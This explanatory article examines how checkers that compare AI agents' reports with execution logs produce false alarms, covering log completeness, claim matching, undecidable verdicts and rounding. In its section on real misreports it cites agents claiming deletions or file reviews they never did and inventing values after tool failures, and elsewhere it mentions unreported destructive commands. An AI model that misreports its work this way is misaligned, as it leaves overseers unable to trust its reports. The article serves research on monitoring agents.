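# Why true reports by AI agents fail to match execution logs: the sources of false alarms

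## What a discrepancy check compares, and when its flag is a false alarm

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages or calls other services, then writes its user a report of what it did. Many users read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied more than 5,000 coding sessions by working developers. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report contained four claims, or checkable statements.

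Agents' reports are sometimes wrong, so researchers and developers have built programs called checkers that compare a report's claims with the execution log, the record of tool calls and system events that software writes while the agent works. The checker flags any claim that does not match the log. Sometimes the agent has taken credit for work it never did, but checkers also flag true claims, because a claim and a log can differ for reasons unrelated to honesty.

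### The records and their writers

The model writes the report, while the harness (also called the scaffold) records the execution log. The harness is the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. For each call, it typically stores the tool's name, the arguments, the result, a time and a run identifier, which is a label that ties log events to one execution of one agent. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, comparing the report with the log is informative because the agent does not write the log.

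The log is independent of the model's prose, but usually not of the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness writes the record. This record can be incomplete. The same study ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, and compared its saved records with a second log that the sandbox wrote outside the harness. In 19 of 28 runs under one model, the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had sent and the harness had refused. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) captures coding sessions through hooks, small programs that run before and after a tool call. It also keeps the full transcript, because hooks may not intercept every way an agent can use a tool.

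The systems that the agent touches, such as the operating system, a mail gateway or a database server, have their own logs below the tool-call log. Other software writes these logs in its own vocabulary, often under another team's control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a constructed case in which a document agent sends email for a firm. The agent's log records a call to a mail tool, the authorization server records the permission that a person granted, and the mail gateway records a delivery with a fingerprint of the attachment. At one point the gateway's log has four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log has three. The gateway's log is not enough to determine who sent the extra email, since people may use the same account.

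Finally, a check can inspect the resulting state, meaning the files, database rows or orders that exist once the agent has stopped, without considering how they came about. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a coding session whose report stated that pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory held 10. Counting the files was enough to settle that claim, though it would not have shown who created them or whether someone had deleted a few in the meantime. Some systems also keep a signed receipt from the software that ran the call.

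### From a sentence to a verdict

A check has four steps, and each can turn a true claim into a flag.

The checker first splits the report into claims, usually with a language model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small Claude model for this and obtained 20,641 claims. About 63% asserted an action ("I edited the config"), 32% an outcome ("the bug is fixed") and 5% that the agent had left something alone. Outcome claims are the hardest to confirm from a log because it records calls and their results, not whether a bug is fixed. The splitting can also introduce errors. A model may drop the word "about", omit an exception or produce a claim that the agent never made. When the researchers hand-checked the same model on a related task, extracting the steps of an agent's plan, 33 of the 171 steps it returned were not in the text. An invented claim will rarely match a log event, so the checker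 is likely to flag it as a discrepancy in the agent's report.

Next the checker selects candidate log events by run identifier, time or tool, and this selection may leave out the event that would have established the claim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where they asked coding agents to review sets of files and checked which files the agents had opened. Many agents handed part of the reading to sub-agents, helper agents that they start themselves, and the commercial products store sub-agent activity in separate session records. The researchers' software therefore adds those records to the main transcript. Without that step, any file that only a sub-agent had opened would have counted as unread.

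Matching comes third. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried fixed rules first: a claim naming a file or command goes to the first log entry whose target contains that string. The rule is cheap, and one can see how it would misfire, since an agent normally reads a file before editing it and a claim about the edit may land on the read. A claim that the agent did *not* touch something works in reverse and passes when no entry touches it. A second model judged what the rules could not place, slightly more than half of all the verdicts. On 99 of these, a human coder who could not see the model's answer agreed with it only 56% of the time. Most of the disagreement ran in the agent's favour, with the model finding support for 37 claims where the human found none. In seven cases it went the other way, and those seven are the ones that produce false alarms. (The sample was stratified, so the counts do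 not translate into rates.)

A reviewer who sees only the flag cannot tell whether the report is wrong or was matched to the log incorrectly. Kim and colleagues address this in their design. Ordinary code parses the captured records, and a model then links claims to events. The interface keeps a log of the linking, so a reviewer can distinguish an error by the agent from an error in the linking.

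Last, the checker applies a decision rule to whatever it has matched, and the rule may require more than the claim asserts. Yang and colleagues describe an example from their detector, FaithDetector. A report stated that `npm install`, the standard command for installing JavaScript packages, had generated a file named `package-lock.json`. The file was absent beforehand, and the command then succeeded in the same directory. The command normally creates that file, so the human annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because no later step had confirmed that the file existed. The splitting, selection and matching were all correct, but the rule required one more observation than a competent engineer would.

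### Contradiction and missing support

A contradiction is a log event that is incompatible with the claim. For example, the report says that all tests pass, but the log contains a failing test run on the same version of the code. Missing support means that the log contains no event that would establish the claim. Both show up as "no match", although they are very different as evidence.

How much a missing entry proves depends on whether the log is complete. When the alleged violation is itself an absence, such as a permission that nobody granted, Zhao counts a claim as contradicted only if the record that should hold the entry is complete for the relevant period. In the email case, one message has no matching permission in any surviving record, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. Calling this a violation would be an error, because the permission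 may have been granted even though no record of it survives. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", a third option beside "supported" and "contradicted", and Zhao reports the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

There is a short proof that the third verdict is necessary. Take two possible histories, *w*₁ and *w*₂. In *w*₁ the agent made the call and the log lost the entry. In *w*₂ the agent never made the call. The surviving records are identical:

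*R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂)

A checker reads only *R*, so it must return the same verdict in both histories. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in *w*₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁. Zhao states the general result as a lemma. If the same records fit both a history in which the claim holds and one in which it fails, a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable". Using a more capable model as the checker does not change this, because *R* does not contain the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

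A checker with only two verdicts therefore needs a default for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, and a check meant to catch false reports will tend to flag them. For example, *MCAIR* (2026), a work on monitoring agents, defines unfaithful completion through two yes-or-no judgments: whether the execution record supports that the agent completed the task, and whether the report claims completion. A report is unfaithful when the first answer is no and the second is yes. But the first answer has to be no both when the record shows a failure and when it shows nothing either way, and in the second case the definition labels the report unfaithful only because the record is incomplete. Passing every claim that the record doesn't contradict would avoid those false alarms, but it would also pass any invented action that would leave no trace even if it were real.

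FaithDetector returns only "faithful" or "unfaithful". Data from Yang and colleagues give some idea of how often a third verdict would be needed. They collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected, which should be the easy cases. For 56 of them, about one in seven, the records did not establish the relevant state of the work, and the researchers left them unresolved.

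The evidence needed also depends on the kind of claim. Zhao's example is a statement about *every* email in a month, so one counterexample refutes it, and only checking every email can support it. Agents' reports more often contain claims like "I did X". One good log event supports such a claim, but the absence of one refutes it only if the log is complete. Smyth and colleagues produced such a log by running each agent in an isolated container and capturing every tool call and its output. They counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Under those conditions, which few production logs come close to meeting, the absence of any trace of a file is good evidence that the agent never opened it.

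### What counts as a false alarm

A benign mismatch is a difference between the report and the log when the claim is true. A false alarm is a flag raised on a true claim. A benign mismatch becomes a false alarm only when a checker flags it, so changing either the log or the checker can reduce the number of false alarms.

Under both definitions, whether a flag is a false alarm depends on whether the claim is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report stating "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched through the test files but never run a test. If the tests would have passed, a flag on that claim is a false alarm, although most reviewers would welcome it because the agent had no grounds for the claim. Yang and colleagues instead count a claim as unfaithful when it goes beyond what the records establish, whether or not it is true. Error rates measured against these two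 standards cannot be compared.

In practice, human labels stand in for the truth, and they miss some errors. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, scored a set of model-based judges against expert annotations of agent errors. On manual review, they found that the judges had caught real errors that the annotators had missed, each of which the scoring counted as a false positive. Some of the "false alarms" in published figures are presumably of this kind, so any measured rate calls for caution, including the finding that annotators had accepted the flagged claim in roughly one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms.

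An operator who learns to dismiss flags because some are false alarms will miss real misreports, which are common. In a mailbox-cleaning task that *AgentDecept* (2026) describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all eligible threads. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, counts 679 cases of agents misrepresenting the actions they had performed; in one, the agent reported updating 15 files but had updated 14. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Smyth and colleagues found that 52.8% of the runs in which an agent left files unopened ended with an explicit claim of a complete review. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim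 in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37%).

### Three depots, four flags

In this constructed example, a simple checker examines a true report. An agent is assigned to order fuel from three depots. At 10:00 it reports, "I sent the fuel request to all three depots; total demand is about 48,000 litres."

The first half of the sentence contains three claims, one per depot, and the second half contains a fourth. All four are true. The call to depot A succeeded at 09:58, but its log entry does not appear until 10:04. The first call to depot B timed out, and the agent retried it successfully with the same idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that repeated attempts take effect only once. A sub-agent made the call to depot C under its own run identifier. The three requests were for 16,200, 15,900 and 15,750 litres, 47,850 in total.

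The checker runs at 10:00, as soon as the report arrives. It reads the log entries under the agent's own run identifier, requires exactly one call per depot, with the status "success", and looks for the figure 48,000 in some tool output.

| Claim | What happened | What the checker finds at 10:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent to depot A | Call succeeded at 09:58 | No entry for depot A | Flag |
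| Request sent to depot B | First attempt timed out, retry succeeded | Two calls, one of them timed out | Flag |
| Request sent to depot C | Sub-agent made the call | No entry for depot C under this run identifier | Flag |
| Total is about 48,000 litres | The amounts add up to 47,850 | No tool output containing 48,000 | Flag |

The selection step caused the flags for depots A and C by searching too early in the log in one case and under the wrong label in the other. The matching step caused the flag for the total by searching for a string that no tool would be expected to print. In all three cases, the check found no support for the claim. Only the claim about depot B has a log entry that resembles a contradiction, but that entry shows only that no answer came back before the timeout. The decision rule treated the second attempt as a discrepancy.

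An operator can't see any of this from the checker's output. If the agent had never contacted depot A, the log at 10:00 would have held the same entries, and the checker would have raised the same flag.

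## Why one sentence can correspond to many log events or to none

The checker in the depot example required exactly one successful call per depot. That rule assumes that each claim corresponds to one log event, which is often untrue even when the log is complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich print several claims beside the logs from the same sessions. One agent wrote that it had posted a review comment on a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase), and the log showed one command doing so. Another wrote "Committed merge resolution," and the log showed a merge, several searches for conflict markers, three file edits, a commit and a push. A human reader accepted both claims. A phrase like "updated the configuration" can easily cover dozens of reads, writes and process launches.

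Multiple claims can also match one log event, because one shell command often does several things that a report mentions separately. In the `npm install` case that FaithDetector flagged, "installed the dependencies" and "generated the lock file" would be two claims about one log event. If a checker lets each event support only one claim, the second claim has no match.

### From "sent the request" down to system calls

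The claim "I sent the fuel request to depot A" corresponds to one tool call in the harness's log. The tool's code turns the call into an HTTP request, the kind of message that browsers and web servers exchange, perhaps after an extra request for an access token. To send the HTTP request, the program makes a series of system calls, each asking the operating system for a small service.

| Level | What the record contains | What it leaves open |
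|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Tool name, depot "A", 16,200 litres, status "success" | Whether anything reached the depot |
| HTTP request | A message to the depot's server, response code 200 | Whether the depot accepted the order |
| System calls | A `connect` to a numeric address, then writes and reads | Which depot it was, and what the message contained |

The lower levels have more entries but lack some of the details in the tool call. A `connect` entry contains an address and a port, and the bytes that follow are usually encrypted, so a checker searching the system calls for "depot A" or "16,200" would usually find neither. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes the same gap for coding agents. A shell command in the agent's log does not prove that the corresponding process ran, and the operating system's log records network connections without identifying the agent actions that caused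 them.

Success at one level also doesn't guarantee success at the next. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that cloud systems treat a service that returns HTTP code 200 as healthy, but that for agents the code is no evidence of correctness. The depot's server might return 200 and put the order in a queue that nobody reads. The agent could then truthfully say "I sent the request" but arguably not "I ordered the fuel."

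A count depends on whether it covers events or the records of them. Wong and Chen's software counts occurrences and pieces of evidence separately for each relation, such as one between a process and a file. Seventeen separate openings of a file count as seventeen occurrences, while seventeen copies of the record of one identified event can count as one occurrence with seventeen pieces of evidence. A checker that counts raw entries would treat these cases alike, and could flag the true report "I opened the file once".

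### One act under many descriptions

Better logging would not remove the difference in level, because one act has many true descriptions. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who, by moving a pump handle up and down, pumps water, replenishes a house's supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisons the inhabitants. She asks whether there are as many actions as descriptions. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson gives the example that most later discussions use. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts these as four descriptions of one action: "I do not do four things, but only one".

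*Act individuation and basic acts*, a University of Notre Dame course handout, contrasts Anscombe and Davidson, who count flipping the switch and turning on the light as one action, with Alvin Goldman, who counts them as two. On either view the hand moves once and a log of the switch would have one entry, so the dispute matters to a checker only when a report states how many actions the agent took ("I did three things").

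That entry also has one fixed wording, chosen by whoever wrote the tool. For example, a log might record a call to `write_file` with a path and some text. By making that call, the agent may also have raised a timeout, updated the configuration and unblocked a nightly job, but the entry describes only the file write. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Anscombe orders such descriptions by asking "Why?" repeatedly: a man moves his arm because he is pumping, and pumps because he is replenishing the water supply. Asking an agent why it wrote the file produces a similar series, and agents tend to report the later descriptions because users care about those.

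Each step up from an action to its effect depends on a circumstance that the log may not contain. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the bulb works, and writing the file updates the configuration only if the service reads that file. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page sent its own limit of 100 with every query, so the new default never applied. "Raised the default limit" was true, but the promise about the page was false. The log entry for the edit would have been the same if the page had used the default.

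Anscombe also asks when the man does the poisoning, if "he is poisoning the inhabitants" is a true description of the pumping, since the inhabitants drink the water later. "Unblocked the nightly job" raises the same question. The write is logged in the afternoon, but the event that makes the description true happens at night, when the job runs. A checker that looks for the unblocking among the afternoon's entries will not find it.

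### Verbs for doing and verbs for results

A claim about an action, such as "ran the tests," should match an event in the log, and it is true whether the tests pass or fail. But if the agent claims a result, such as "fixed the bug," the claim is true only if the bug is gone and the agent's work is the reason.

Simple rules can check many claims that use action verbs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gives coding agents small repositories and one-line instructions, then uses counts and fixed lists of strings to compare what they did and said. For example, it counts runs in which the agent claimed that the tests pass without having run any. That claim is about a result, but it presupposes that the agent ran the tests, so the rule only needs to look for a test run.

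Verbs such as "pushed" and "created" usually correspond to a particular command that produces the result and returns a confirmation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported creating pull request 117, but the log showed eleven commands inspecting an automated build, then file reads, and nothing that creates a pull request. The hand coder rejected the claim. A rule that looks only for `gh pr create` would have rejected it too, but it would also reject a true report from an agent that created its pull request through GitHub's general-purpose API. Almost every verb describes something that several commands can do, and a list of those commands is never quite complete.

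When an agent reports that something is "fixed", "works" or is "complete", a matching log event is weak evidence that the report is true. Of the 339 problem claims that Yang and colleagues could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task, and in 56 the agent had treated a real edit or an intermediate check as proof of some further effect. One agent added calls to initialise a database and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. However, the routine it called discarded every command because each chunk began with a comment. A checker that accepts the edit as support would pass this report, but one that requires direct confirmation of every result would flag many true reports.

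*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a builder's final report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Failure on later hidden tests does not count against a report about the tests run during development. Nine reports were unsupported by this standard, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly created agents, the builder claimed that code worked or had been verified, but that code, or the part the claim covered, had never run in its final form. A log can show this kind of contradiction, but it is weaker evidence that the work succeeded because, as *AgentSWE* also notes, a completed entry in a log of effects does not establish that the workspace reached the intended state.

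### True claims with no event of their own

Some claims are true even though the agent made no tool call that corresponds to them. Suppose an agent reports, "I reviewed the deployment guide." The user may have pasted the guide into the request, or the harness may have loaded it when the session began. The guide is then already in the model's context, the material it works from when it produces its next output, so the agent can review it without opening the file. A checker that looks for a read operation will find none.

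Wong and Chen warn that a hook supplying the body of a file doesn't prove that the operating system read the file. So the absence of a read by the operating system doesn't prove that the agent lacked the text. Searching everything that entered the context, including the user's messages, would establish whether the text was available. This would extend the test that Smyth and colleagues applied to files, but it wouldn't settle how much attention "reviewed" implies.

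The report "I ensured that backups are enabled" can be true even if the agent changed nothing. If backups were already on, the agent should check the setting and leave it alone. The log then contains a read but no write, and a checker that associates "ensured" with a change will flag a true claim. The claim is harder to judge if the agent never looked at the setting. Backups are on, as reported, but most readers take "ensured" to mean that somebody checked, and the log records no check.

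An agent can compare two designs, choose the simpler one or decide that a warning is harmless just by generating text, so no tool call is logged for these steps. The reasoning text could in principle serve as the record, but only 670 of the 5,851 sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus contained any recorded thinking, with a median length of 40 characters. Claims that the agent left something alone have no matching event either.

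Under Yang and colleagues' annotation rules, a missing test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful.

### Grouping events into activities

One way to narrow the gap is to describe the log's events at the same level as the report. Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs how organisations work from the event logs of their software, have been trying to do this for years. De Leoni and Dundar (2019), in *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, note that this software may also record events at a level too low to match the concepts people use in the business. The remedy is event abstraction, which Mannhardt and Tax (2017), in *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models*, define as grouping low-level events into higher-level activities.

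Suppose an agent's log contains this sequence:

⟨read settings.yaml, search for "timeout", read service.py, write settings.yaml, restart service, fetch status page⟩

An abstraction method might turn the six events into three activities (inspect, edit, check) or into one (update the configuration). Mannhardt and Tax find small recurring patterns in the log, then replace the matching events with higher-level ones. De Leoni and Dundar cut each trace into sessions and treat each session as a single activity, using automatic clustering and visualisation. *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques* (2016) trains a model on traces whose activities are already labelled and applies it to the rest of the log.

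Labels are the weak point, because a checker would compare an activity's name with the report, and the method in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) does not discover names for the activities it finds. The supervised method gets its names from the people who labelled the training data. The boundaries between activities are also partly a matter of choice. Many methods have a parameter that sets how coarse the groups are, so there is no single correct answer to whether the sequence above is three activities or one. When two patterns resemble each other, it can be unclear which activity an event belongs to. Some events fit no pattern, and *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* copies them into the new log unchanged. De Leoni and Dundar describe a general trade-off in which most methods need a lot of domain knowledge, and those that do without it are less accurate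 or rest on stronger assumptions.

LEDGER, the review system by Kim and colleagues, applies the idea to agents. It groups some records mechanically, such as a tool call and its result, which share an identifier. A language model then gathers these groups into phases such as "inspect", "execute" and "validate". Kim and colleagues call everything built on the parsed records an interpretation, which may be incomplete, unstable or wrong.

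The grouping can still show a reviewer details that the report has compressed. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. It then checked how similar functions handle missing inputs, added a guard and a new test, and ran the tests again. The final status mentioned one passing run, but the graph contained two, each covering different behaviour. A checker comparing the number of test runs would find a discrepancy, although nothing in the report was false.

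### Linking model traffic to the operating system

Another approach connects the two levels without changing either. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes an agent from outside using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Some attach to the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, which encrypt outgoing traffic and decrypt incoming traffic, so AgentSight captures the agent's exchange with the model in readable form. Others record system calls such as `execve` (start a program), `openat2` (open a file) and `connect`.

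AgentSight then links a model's response to the system events that follow, using three signals. It traces which process started which, so that programs the agent launched indirectly still count as the agent's. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response. It also compares the file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of the system calls. In one test, an agent had to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a planted attack, and AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37. A second language model then read the linked trace and wrote an analysis of it. A person or a model still has to decide whether the 37 events amount to "built the project".

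*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps in AgentSight's linking. AgentSight follows only the agent's own process tree, and its time window is short. Suppose an agent schedules a nightly backup and reports the next morning that it ran. The event that would confirm the report has no link to the agent, because the system's scheduler started the backup outside the agent's process tree, hours after the agent's last instruction. Matching text can also confuse different files, since two directories may each contain a file called `config.yaml`. AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to the files and connections that an agent touches, and later processes inherit it. This slowed the three tasks that Bao and colleagues timed by at most 8%, but they have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

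Wong and Chen deal with uncertain links by allowing their software to make none. For a shell command *s* that the agent declared, let *K*(*s*) be the set of observed processes that could be that command, within a window of at most three seconds by default. Then:

link(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, and no link otherwise

When two candidates are plausible, the software makes no link rather than choosing the nearer one, and a checker can report the result as "undetermined". This rule still produces a false link if the collector missed the real process and only one lookalike remains as a candidate. Wong and Chen found this error through their own controls, and they mark every link made by this rule as inferred and non-causal.

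### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the difference in level between claims and tool calls in SWE-chat, a corpus of 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. To make the two comparable, they sorted both into six action types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and sub-agents) and OTHER. They classified tool calls by tool name and command, and claims by cues in their wording.

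Their main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. If *L* is the set of actions in the log and match(*c*) is the action matched to claim *c*, then

Om = 1 − |{*a* ∈ *L* : match(*c*) = *a* for some claim *c*}| / |*L*|

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the mean omission (the share of actions a report did not mention) was 0.906 and the median was 0.949.

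The formula makes a high omission rate unavoidable when an agent makes few claims about many actions. Each claim can match at most one action, so omission can't fall below 1 − (claims ÷ actions). With the median figures of four claims and 59 actions, the lowest possible value is 1 − 4/59, or 0.932. An agent that edits thirty files and writes "I renamed the function in all thirty files" has accounted for every edit, yet the formula counts 29 of them as omitted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call their estimate conservative because the model that did part of the matching was lenient and could only raise the number of matched actions. They are right about the model, but the one-action limit lowers that number and so raises the omission rate.

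They also gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. Against the real log, these lists had a mean F1 of 0.202. F1 combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed, and a perfect score is 1. Length also explains much of this low score, since even a flawless list of four actions from a log of 59 would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.127.

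Leaving 55 file reads out of a report doesn't make its remaining claims false. The exception is a claim to completeness, such as "the only file I changed was settings.yaml", which is false if the agent edited any other file. In this corpus, omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it did little to distinguish good sessions from bad ones.

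A checker that flagged every unmentioned log event would therefore raise more than fifty flags on a typical truthful report. Looking for the few omissions that a user would mind makes more sense. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the tool calls (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* counts runs in which an agent ran a destructive command and never mentioned it. Like alerting the prowler in Davidson's example, deleting a directory may be part of a true description of what the agent did, but not the description the report uses.

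### Ninety-nine claims checked by hand

The full results of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check show the matching model's errors in more detail. The human coder marked each of the 99 claims as either supported or not supported by an action in the log.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.185, too low for the researchers to rely on the model's verdicts. They report that 35.3% of claims in the full data were rated unsupported, but they draw no conclusion from that figure.

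The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human rejected, but it also rejected 7 of the 36 that the human accepted, so 7 of its 33 rejections in this sample were wrong by the human's standard. A model can therefore accept far too many claims overall and still produce false alarms. Because the researchers stratified the sample by type of verdict, none of these fractions estimates a rate for agents' reports in general.

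An earlier round of coding perhaps shows the difference in level between claims and log events more clearly. It allowed a third answer, "partial", which accounted for 77% of the judgements. The researchers switched to a forced yes or no because kappa is less informative when so many judgements fall in the middle category. But "partial" is a natural answer when a claim describes a result and the log contains some of the steps towards it. Forcing a choice makes the coding easier to score, but each coder must then decide how many steps are enough for a yes.

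### What a shared vocabulary can settle

Agent products give the same operation different names, and a common vocabulary removes that source of mismatch. Wong and Chen translate the events of several coding agents into one set of terms, so later analysis does not depend on which product wrote them. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes work to extend OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, with conventions for AI agents. OpenTelemetry records an operation as a "span" with a start, an end, a parent and a set of tags. The right unit for an agent is unsettled, since a single model call is too small and recording a whole run takes a lot of resources.

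Crude vocabularies can also create mismatches. For example, an agent may change a setting by running a text-replacement command in the shell. If the mapping uses only the tool's name, the event becomes EXECUTE, while "edited the settings" in the report becomes WRITE. Using the command as well as the tool name solves this case, and engineers can work through similar ones.

No set of names for log events can settle which events count as "updated", "reviewed" or "fixed", because that depends on what the service reads, what the user asked for and how much care the verb implies. A team can define these words itself, for instance by deciding that "tested" means a named test command succeeded after the last edit. Its checker will then apply the word consistently, but it will also flag an agent that tested the page by opening it in a browser.

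## Paraphrase, rounding and computed totals

Even when a claim corresponds to exactly one log event, a checker may fail to match them because the same value takes a different form in each. If the agent writes "3 pm" and the log has `15:00`, a checker that compares them as strings will flag the difference. The forms differ because agents write for people, who would rather read one rounded total than three exact amounts, while software writes logs in whatever format its programmers chose.

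The usual remedy is to normalise both values by converting them to one standard form before comparing them. Each invented example below gives a true claim, its log entry and a rule that makes them match. The last column gives a false claim that the same rule would also pass.

| Report | Log | Rule | False claim that also passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cancelled the order" | Status `void` | Treat "cancelled", "refunded" and `void` as synonyms | "I refunded the order", when no money went back |
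| "I deleted the All Hands meeting" | Deleted event `All Hands` | Ignore extra words in a title | "I deleted the All Hands rehearsal", when that is a separate event |
| "The call is at 3 pm", to a user in London | `2026-10-07T15:00+01:00` | Ignore the time zone | The same sentence to a user in New York, where the call starts at 10 am |
| "I copied all 5 GB" | 5,368,709,120 bytes copied | Accept either meaning of gigabyte, 10⁹ or 2³⁰ bytes | The same sentence, when the copy stopped at 5,000,000,000 bytes |
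| "Temperatures will average 14 °C" | 12, 13 and 17 °C | Accept the mean of logged values | "Wednesday will be 14 °C", when the forecast for Wednesday is 17 °C |

Some rules, such as ignoring capital letters, do almost no harm. The rules in the table discard information that certain claims depend on, and a programmer who writes one to stop a single false alarm may not think of those claims.

### The depot total

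In the depot example, no tool printed a total, so checking the claim that total demand was "about 48,000 litres" against the log requires arithmetic as well as a change of format.

A better checker would work out that the claim concerns a sum over three requests, take the three amounts from the log and add them:

16,200 + 15,900 + 15,750 = 47,850

It would then compare the result with the reported figure, allowing a tolerance *τ*:

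|48,000 − 47,850| = 150 ≤ *τ*

For a rounded number, a natural tolerance is half the unit of rounding. The figure 48,000 looks rounded to the nearest thousand, so *τ* is 500 and the claim passes. A fixed percentage is simpler but cruder. With a tolerance of 1%, a true total of 47,850 would also support "48,200 litres", although no ordinary rounding produces that figure. The half-unit rule rejects it, because 48,200 looks rounded to the nearest hundred and *τ* is then only 50. However, applying this rule means guessing the unit, since trailing zeros don't show how far the writer rounded, and 48,000 litres could also be an exact total.

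An agent that rounds before adding can make a larger error. Three requests of 16,400 litres come to 49,200, but if the agent first rounds each to 16,000, it will report 48,000, which the checker should flag. With *n* amounts rounded to the nearest thousand, the reported sum can be wrong by as much as 500*n* litres.

To recompute a total correctly, the checker also needs to find all the right log events. At 10:00 it could find only depot B's requests under the agent's own run identifier, so it would have calculated a total of 15,900 litres. That would seem to contradict the agent's report, but only because two of the three amounts were missing. If the checker later found every entry but counted both attempts at depot B, it would get 63,750 litres. It should therefore confirm that it has one amount for each depot before adding them, and otherwise return "undetermined".

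### How much imprecision ordinary speech permits

Linguists have studied how far a statement can depart from the facts before listeners object. In *Pragmatic Halos*, Lasersohn (1999) argues that if someone says Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived fifteen seconds after three, the statement is strictly false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. One reason for calling it false is that the speaker would contradict it by adding that Mary didn't arrive until slightly after three.

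Lasersohn models this tolerance as a "pragmatic halo", a set of values around the literal one that differ from it only in ways that people can ignore in the context. Let *i* be the instant of three o'clock, and suppose that in context *C* nobody cares about the difference between *i* and two nearby instants, *j* and *k*:

*H*(three o'clock, *C*) = {*i*, *j*, *k*}

If Mary arrived at *k*, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false but close enough to true in *C*. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo, perhaps to only *i* and *j*, in which case "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" is no longer close enough. Even "exactly" usually allows some deviation, since hardly anyone cares about milliseconds.

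Lasersohn argues that words such as "roughly" and "about" change what a sentence literally claims. On his account, "about 48,000 litres" can be literally true when the actual figure is 47,850, while a bare "48,000 litres" would be false but, in most contexts, close enough. So only a flag on the hedged version is strictly a false alarm, though a flag on the bare number, while correct, would usually waste the reviewer's time.

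The size of the halo depends on how people will use the statement. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can ignore a few insomniacs at home but not the same number of guards on watch. In a sleep experiment that one wakeful participant would ruin, "the subjects are asleep" allows no exceptions. A percentage tolerance can't capture this because it measures the size of an error, not its consequences. Reporting 47,850 litres as 48,000 hardly matters to someone planning fuel deliveries, but if a contract capped the order at 47,900 litres, the rounding would make a permitted order look like a breach.

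Approximations can also add up within a sentence. Suppose a context allows times to be off by fifteen minutes and counts anywhere on Mary's block as home. She reaches her block at 3:14 but doesn't enter her house until much later. Lasersohn's basic rule counts "Mary arrived home at three" as close enough, and he leans toward the same judgment, though not firmly. A checker that tests each part of a claim against its own tolerance will pass sentences that are slightly wrong in several places.

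A rounded number can also be reused for a purpose that requires the exact one. In Lauer's *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, someone planning coffee for a council meeting asks how many people will attend and is told "Thirty." The questioner concludes that there will be a quorum, but only 27 people are coming, so the speaker has to take the answer back. If the speaker had said "about thirty", there would have been nothing to retract. Lauer concludes that loose talk is risky whenever the strict value might matter later. A rounded total in an agent's report carries the same risk if a colleague or another program might copy it onto an invoice.

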